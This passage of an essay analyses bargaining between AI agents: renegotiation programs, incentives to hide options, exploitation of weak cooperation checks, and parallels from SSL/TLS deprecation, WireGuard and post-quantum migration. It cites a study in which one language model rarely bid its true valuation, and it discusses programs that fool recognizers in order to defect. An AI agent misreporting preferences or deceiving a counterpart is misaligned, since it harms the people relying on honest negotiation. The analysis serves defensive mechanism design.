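A later proposal tries to limit the damage when both sides insist. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants that have to schedule a meeting. The first slot pays their owners 3 and 1, the second pays 1 and 3, and the third pays 1 each. If each assistant demands its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. The proposed programs can recover from this:

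```
Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent is not a Renegotiator:
        return default(opponent)
    outcome = result of the two default programs playing each other
    shared = improvements on outcome that both programs accept
    if shared is not empty:
        outcome = select(shared)
    return own part of outcome
```

An improvement must leave neither player worse off. Each program can accept a set of improvements, and that set can depend on how the opponent's program chooses its own set. Both programs use the same function, "select", to pick one outcome from those they both accept.

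How much this achieves depends on which outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each player does at least as well by accepting enough improvements to guarantee both players a floor, the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the campaign example, the efficient outcomes are scheme A, scheme B and lotteries between them, so each side's floor is 2. Two stubborn programs could reach it with a lottery that has equal chances of the fair coin toss (3 each) and no deal (1 each).

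The agent can afford to offer this because the counterpart gets no more from it than from accepting scheme A. The conditions for the proof are fairly demanding:

- Each program can read the other exactly and verify that it is a Renegotiator.
- The designers know all the payoffs and choose their programs independently.
- A designer who expects the same payoff from two programs picks the one that accepts more improvements.
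- Each designer is certain that the counterpart won't respond to the additional offers by becoming less accommodating.

Even when all of these hold, renegotiation doesn't remove the incentive to hide a scheme. Suppose the agent supports both schemes and the counterpart has removed scheme A. Their default programs settle on scheme B, which is efficient, so no change could help the agent without hurting the counterpart. Renegotiation therefore doesn't change the outcome, and the counterpart keeps its 4 points.

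Renegotiation matters only if both sides hide a scheme. If they then get the floor, the designers' game becomes:

| | Counterpart supports both | Counterpart supports only B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent supports both | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Agent supports only A | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

Hiding a scheme was a gamble before renegotiation was possible, but now it never leaves a designer worse off. A designer who hides a scheme gets 4 instead of 3 against a flexible opponent, and 2 either way against a stubborn one. If both designers hide a scheme, each gets 2, less than the 2.5 they averaged without renegotiation. Two stubborn programs might renegotiate to something better than the floor, but that would make hiding even more attractive. They also can't count on it, because DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some beliefs leave the players barely above the floor even after many rounds.

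DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, compares the general problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The agenda also concedes that the published algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, which "invites exploitation", and suggests making the offer conditional on the counterpart's not bargaining harder. There are two candidates for what that condition should mean:

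- **Participation independence:** a program's demands are the same whether or not its opponent takes part in renegotiation. The counterpart in the example passes this test, because it insists on scheme B against everyone.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the demands are the same as if their author had known beforehand that the opponent would not take part. A designer who removed scheme A because renegotiation made it safe to do so fails this test. But the source code doesn't record the designer's reasons, so the agent may have no way to check.

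Even a perfect check would only restore the original game of Chicken, in which hiding still helps against an agent that is probably flexible.

The same difficulty applies to any safe Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves no player worse off, however they would otherwise have played. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that such a change can't alter the payoffs of an efficient outcome. Side payments wouldn't help in the campaign example, because schemes A and B both have a total payoff of 6, the highest available, so any payment to the agent under scheme B would come out of the counterpart's 4. In tests on randomly generated games, side payments made safe improvements more common and larger, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

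### A fixed selection rule

The two sides could commit in advance to a rule, such as choosing at random among the schemes they share. This doesn't protect either side if the other offers only a few schemes, because when scheme B is the only one they share, the only possible result is B. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove something similar about their function "select", showing that players can reproduce any outcome of one selection rule under another by changing what they offer. They argue from this that players have no reason to fight over the rule, but it also means that the rule alone can't protect a flexible agent.

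A stricter version would require every program to support both schemes, much as some internet standards list algorithms that all software must support, and would turn away any program that didn't. A counterpart that hid its support for scheme A would then get 1 instead of the 3 it would get by admitting it, so it would have no incentive to hide it. But when an honest counterpart really could support only scheme B, the agent would get 1 instead of 2, and the counterpart would get 1 instead of 4.

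The designers would also have to agree on the rule. A fair coin is the obvious choice in the campaign example because the payoffs mirror each other. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky game they don't, and each designer can find a respectable principle for the rule that suits them. Bach gives the highest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the highest minimum, and a coin toss between them gives the highest product of the two expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either choice alone).

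Existing agent protocols leave this problem to the agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) observe that neither A2A nor MCP guarantees that a negotiation is efficient or resistant to manipulation. They also cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that under any reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options, a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, unless the rule lets one party dictate the result. The theorem is about reported preferences, but leaving a scheme off a list of supported schemes has much the same effect as ranking it last.

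A language model may or may not take advantage of such a rule. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bid in an auction designed so that bidding one's true valuation is always the best policy. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only 3.3% of them, though its bids were close to its valuation. So a designer can't assume that a counterpart will be honest just because it gains nothing by lying, and in the campaign example it gains something by hiding a scheme.

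### Refusing lopsided terms

An agent can also keep scheme B but refuse to use it with a counterpart that doesn't offer scheme A. If it always refuses, it loses the same honest partners as under the strict rule. Yudkowsky (2013) suggests a milder policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent can accept terms it considers unfair, as long as the other side ends up with less than it would have got from the fair deal.

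Suppose the agent considers the coin toss fair and, when a counterpart offers only scheme B, accepts with probability p. The counterpart then gets 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by supporting both schemes if p is below 2/3. With p = 0.6, the counterpart gets 2.8. The agent gets 1.6, compared with 2 if it always accepted and 1 if it always refused.

The policy also hurts an honest counterpart that can support only scheme B. That counterpart gets 2.8 instead of 4, and 40% of its meetings with the agent end without a deal. The policy deters only designers who expect it. In a program game, designers submit their programs without seeing each other's, so a designer who wrongly expects an accommodating agent will still remove scheme A, and both sides lose.

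Two agents with different ideas of fairness can both follow this policy and still make some deals. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to games with any number of players, each with its own "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't consider exploitative. But if the counterpart's designer sincerely believes that scheme B is fair, perhaps because the second charity is doing more of the work, the agent's refusals punish the counterpart for an honest disagreement as they would for a trick.

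An agent could avoid most such disputes by refusing only terms that no impartial standard would choose. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second pair has a lower total, a larger gap between the players and a lower payoff for the worse-off player, so an agent can refuse it without deciding which standard is right. An agent following this rule would accept scheme B, because its payoffs of (2, 4) are those of scheme A with the players swapped.

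## Whether refusing weak schemes costs more than it saves

An agent that accepts only checked proofs gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3 from every honest counterpart that can't supply one. Accepting a weaker scheme would let it cooperate with those counterparts, but would also expose it to some exploiters. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of each it meets.

### When a weak scheme pays

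Suppose an agent has a strong scheme with a sound recognizer, and its designer is thinking of adding a weak scheme that some defectors can pass. With the payoffs used so far for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the addition matters for these counterparts:

| Counterparts | Share | Agent's payoff without the weak scheme | Agent's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and support only the weak scheme | q | 1 | 3 |
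| Defect in any case, and can pass the weak test | r | 1 | 0 |
| Would cooperate under the strong scheme, but exploit the weak one if it is there | s | 3 | 0 |

Nothing changes with anybody else, so the agent's average payoff changes by 2q − r − 3s. Adding the weak scheme pays if

2q > r + 3s.

Let q = 0.10 and r = 0.05. If s = 0.02, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, so the designer should add the scheme, which gains 0.09 points per game. If s = 0.06, the right side is 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23, so the designer should refuse it. The two sides are equal at s = 0.05.

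Only the counterparts in s carry out a downgrade attack in the strict sense. They share a strong scheme with the agent and would have used it if the agent had offered nothing else. The counterparts in r would have defected anyway, and the agent loses only the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection. It loses three times as much to each counterpart in s.

The calculation assumes that the shares are fixed, which is doubtful, especially for s. A counterpart that switches from honest cooperation to exploiting the weak test gets 4 instead of 3, so everyone who uses the strong scheme has a reason to switch. If they make up 60% of all counterparts, one in twelve of them switching is enough to reach the break-even point, and a single published program that fools the weak test might be enough to cause that. The share q can change too. Honest counterparts get 1 instead of 3 when an agent turns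 them away, which gives them a reason to adopt the strong scheme, and an agent that accepts the weak one removes that reason.

The result also depends on how bad it is to be exploited. If the agent lost 10 points when exploited, instead of scoring 0, the condition would be 2q > 11r + 13s. Even the favourable example would then fail, because the left side would be 0.20 and the right side 0.81.

### How long the old versions lasted

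Browser makers faced a version of this choice in October 2014, when Google published the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0. The protocol was nearly 18 years old, and nearly all browsers still supported it. Möller and colleagues wrote that disabling it presented "significant compatibility problems, even today", and recommended marking retried connections instead. Google also began testing a change to Chrome that stopped the fallback to SSL 3.0. It expected the change to break some sites, whose operators would have to update quickly.

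The IETF formally banned each version long after its successor came out, and servers kept accepting the old versions for years after the bans. The table lists the dates alongside Kopriva's counts, mentioned earlier.

| Version | Published | Banned | Web servers that still accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | March 2011 | About 145,000 (December 2025) |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | June 2015 | A little over 1 million (December 2025) |
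| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | March 2021 | Around 22% (end of 2024) |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | March 2021 | Around 22% (end of 2024) |

Support for the old protocols is falling. Kopriva counted almost 2 million servers with SSL 3.0 at the start of 2025, so about half of them disappeared within a year, a decade after the ban. Mail servers lag behind. Kopriva found that around 30% of them still supported TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in late 2024. The delay is partly because operators can't upgrade a program until they have upgraded the libraries and servers it relies on, as The SSL Store's *TLS 1.0 Inches Closer to Full Retirement (Nearly a Decade Later)* points out.

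These counts are a poor measure of q, though, because a server that accepts both TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.3 loses nothing when a browser refuses TLS 1.0. The browser loses access only to sites that support nothing better. Helme found 106 such sites in June 2026, down from 512 four years earlier. Those 106 are about one in 6,000 of the sites for which the crawl recorded a version, so q is now close to zero for a browser, at least among popular sites.

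Server operators had to consider how many of their visitors still needed the old versions. In 2018, 88% of 150,000 monitored sites accepted TLS 1.0, although at many sites the old versions carried only a single-digit percentage of connections (DigiCert, 2018). TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* reported a finding by the security company F5 that the 100 busiest sites were more likely than quieter ones to keep SSL 3.0 and the early versions of TLS. This may be because even a few percent of a large site's visitors is a lot of people.

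The delay did less harm than the server counts suggest, because it is often enough for one end of a connection to refuse the old versions. In March 2021 the SANS Internet Storm Center found that support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had barely changed in six months, but it didn't consider this much of a problem because most browsers would no longer use those versions by default. DROWN is the exception, because the attack worked even when the browser didn't support the weak protocol. An agent can't rely on its counterpart to refuse weak schemes if the counterpart is the attacker.

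### One suite and no negotiation

Designers can avoid the question by supporting only one scheme. The best-known example is WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted tunnels between machines. It has one method for key exchange, one cipher and one hash function, so the two ends never negotiate. In *WireGuard*, the paper that introduced the program, Donenfeld (2017) writes that if somebody finds a hole in one of these algorithms, "all endpoints will be required to update".

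Donenfeld's main reason is that a choice of ciphers makes a protocol far more complicated, and the paper cites the long series of TLS vulnerabilities as evidence. WireGuard for Linux has fewer than 4,000 lines of code, so one person can read all of it. Offering several ciphers also lets users choose a bad one. Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2019), a security consultancy, says many commercial services ended up using the outdated cipher Blowfish by accident because OpenVPN, an older rival to WireGuard, offers a choice of ciphers.

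When Donenfeld proposed adding WireGuard to the Linux kernel, Bottomley (2018), a kernel developer, objected on the kernel's mailing list. He argued that every algorithm eventually needs replacing, and that if WireGuard succeeded, many machines would depend on it by then. On "crypto failure day", as he called it, the developers could either release a version that cut off everyone who hadn't updated, or rush to add support for several versions and make mistakes. He asked only for the ability to run two versions of the protocol, not for a choice of ciphers.

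Donenfeld (2018) replied that WireGuard could already support a new version. Each message starts with a number for its type, so a new version can use new numbers and run alongside the old one. Both ends also hash the names of the algorithms into the first step of the handshake, so two machines with different algorithms can't connect by mistake. Bottomley wanted the developers to test a version change straight away, before anyone needed it. Tarreau (2018), another participant, added that nobody would test a new version if it meant losing all their existing users, so old and new have to run side by side for a while.

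WireGuard's position is therefore less strict than "one scheme only" suggests. The disagreement was mostly about whether to prepare the changeover in advance. Donenfeld had little sympathy for supporting old versions indefinitely. Donenfeld's message to the WireGuard mailing list, *Cipher Agility* (2017), recommended keeping insecure machines on a separate network. In *Future changes in crypto algorithms* (2018), a user, Malerba, objected that no organisation can update every machine at once, and that some can't be offline in the meantime. One answer in the same discussion was to have a single machine run both versions and connect the two networks while the other machines switched to the new version.

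Agents could use a compromise similar to the separate network. A charity could deal with weak-scheme partners through a second agent that controls a tenth of the usual budget, and treat the other nine tenths as if both sides had defected. The charity would get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 points from an honest partner and 0.9 from an exploiter. A counterpart that could use the strong scheme gets 3 by doing so and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 by exploiting the weak one, so it has no reason to switch, and s falls to zero, unless it can deal with both agents under different names. With s at zero, accepting the weak scheme is better than refusing it whenever 2q > r, but the gain is a tenth of what it would be with the whole budget.

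### How fast a scheme can lose its strength

A scheme's status as "strong" or "weak" can change within days, although the discussion so far has treated it as settled. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of conference slides, many saw it as a successor to Falcon, which NIST had already picked for a standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK in two rounds over two years.

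On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the language model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in that grid that nobody had exploited before. Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover a key of size n by finding the shortest steps between points in grids of only n/2 + 1 dimensions. That task gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows.

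The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength, but HAWK's appeal depended on small keys. Its designers had known of the attack since June, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they had helped to verify it. They withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

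Withdrawing HAWK took a day, while withdrawing SSL 3.0 took decades. The inequality explains most of the difference. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its q was zero. NIST also had other candidates, which the attack didn't affect.

For the same reason, an agent loses less by removing a failed scheme if it has a spare. Suppose 60% of an agent's counterparts are honest and cooperate with it under scheme A. Then somebody publishes a program that fools A's recognizer, and 25% of counterparts, who would have defected anyway, start using the program.

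- **Without a spare**, switching A off would lose all the honest partners, so q = 0.60. Since 2q = 1.20 is far more than r = 0.25, the agent does better by keeping the broken scheme and letting a quarter of its counterparts exploit it.
- **With a spare**, scheme B, that all but 5% of counterparts can use instead of A, q = 0.05. Now 2q = 0.10 is less than 0.25, and the agent should switch A off.

So a designer without a spare scheme may have good reason to leave a known weakness in place, as server operators did for years. A spare is useful only if counterparts already have it and it doesn't fail for the same reason as the scheme it replaces. While it is enabled, it also exposes the agent to anyone who can exploit it. Both sides can avoid this by installing the spare but leaving it disabled until they need it, provided that disabling it really prevents its use, which wasn't true of SSL 2.0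 in OpenSSL.

Somebody also has to decide that a scheme has failed. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, which made it easy to check. The same model's other main result, a faster attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, took two researchers nearly a month to confirm. Failures would be easier to confirm for agents' cooperation schemes, because a single run of a program that passes a recognizer and then defects would be enough to show the failure.

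### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The largest changeover now under way is to post-quantum methods, because a big enough quantum computer could break the classical methods for both key exchange and signatures. No such computer exists yet, but attackers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later, so key exchange came first. By June 2026, 358,115 sites in Helme's crawl, about 44% of those that responded, used a post-quantum key exchange called X25519MLKEM768.

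The name joins two algorithms, X25519, a classical form of Diffie–Hellman, and ML-KEM-768, a post-quantum method. Both ends run both algorithms and derive their keys from the combined results. According to the IETF's *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, such hybrids are meant to stay secure even if somebody breaks all but one of the component algorithms. If the two ends instead choose one algorithm from a menu, an attacker may need to break only the weakest.

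An agent can combine recognizers in the same way, by cooperating only if both accept. The programs that can exploit it are then those that fool both tests (E₁ ∩ E₂), rather than those that fool either one (E₁ ∪ E₂). But the agent also refuses to cooperate with any honest counterpart that passes only one test. TLS hybrids avoid this problem between up-to-date machines, because both ends run both algorithms. With machines that lack ML-KEM, they fall back to plain X25519.

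That fallback is reasonably safe for now. If an attacker deletes the hybrid from a browser's offer, the browser can detect the change from the server's signature in TLS 1.3. The signature is classical, but it only has to resist forgery until the handshake ends, and no quantum computer can forge one today. Once one can, an attacker could forge the signature and hide the downgrade.

Post-quantum signatures will protect sites from false certificates only when browsers stop accepting classical signatures. In *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap*, a plan for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Benjamin and DeBlasio (2026) say that the first stage, adding post-quantum options, brings no security benefit by itself. Even if a site adopts them, an attacker could break the key of any classical certificate authority that the browser still trusts and issue a false certificate for the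 site. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for a large part of the web, agrees that only disabling the old methods prevents downgrades, but adds that this isn't feasible on the open web while some browsers and servers support nothing else.

Refusing weak schemes is feasible within a single organisation. Valenta and Guthrie's *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* describes how Cloudflare's customers can secure the link between Cloudflare and their own servers by replacing the whole list of trusted authorities with post-quantum ones. Strictness can still block honest parties unexpectedly. To add the new signatures, Cloudflare updated a library it had not updated for four years, and the newer code enforced a rule about certificates that the old code had ignored. Despite weeks of testing and a slow release, the updated library rejected some customers' valid connections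 on 10 June 2026, and Cloudflare had to reverse the change and make an exception.

The Chromium plan also includes a stopgap for the open web. A site could send browsers a header meaning "require post-quantum", and for a set period, such as a year, they would refuse classical certificates from that site while accepting them from others. This reduces s in the inequality without giving up q. An agent that remembers which counterparts have passed the strong scheme, as suggested earlier, has the same advantage. If its records covered five sixths of the counterparts in s, s would fall from 0.06 to 0.01. The weak scheme would then be worth adding again, since 0.20 is more than 0.05 + 0.03.

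The HSTS header, which tells a browser to use only encrypted connections to a site for a set period, doesn't protect the browser's first visit. Browsers could ship with a list of sites that require encryption, but the list would grow too long as more sites joined. And if a site sends the header and then finds a fault in its encryption setup, some visitors may be unable to reach it until the period ends.

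Benjamin and DeBlasio therefore want to replace the header with a stage in which browsers accept only certificates signed by post-quantum authorities, even if the site's own key is still classical. There are far fewer authorities than sites, and many sites already renew their certificates automatically, so this stage could come much sooner than a full changeover. The stage would protect a site with a post-quantum key as long as no post-quantum authority has also signed a classical key for it. Sites with only classical keys would remain open to attack, but visitors could still reach them.

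WireGuard has no list of algorithms to extend, so adopting ML-KEM would require a new version, as a kernel developer noted in *Kernel ML-KEM implementation plans* (2026). Bottomley had wanted to rehearse that upgrade. Spooren's outside proposal, *Adding message type 5/6 for PQC* (2026), uses the spare message numbers that Donenfeld had pointed to. Old machines would work as before. But if an administrator has entered a post-quantum key for a partner, WireGuard would silently reject any classical handshake from that partner. This sets the scheme for each partner in advance, and because WireGuard users exchange keys before they connect, it protects the first connection too.

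The last stage of the Chromium plan removes every classical option, along with TLS 1.2, which can't support post-quantum methods. Benjamin and DeBlasio expect it to take "a very, very long time". Refusing TLS 1.2 today would cut a browser off from about 11% of the sites for which Helme recorded a version, while refusing TLS 1.0 would cut it off from almost none. For now, some services only give warnings. How's My SSL?'s *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) says the service's test for browsers and other clients will rate TLS 1.2 connections as "Bad" from 14 December 2026, along with TLS 1.3 connections that lack post-quantum key exchange.
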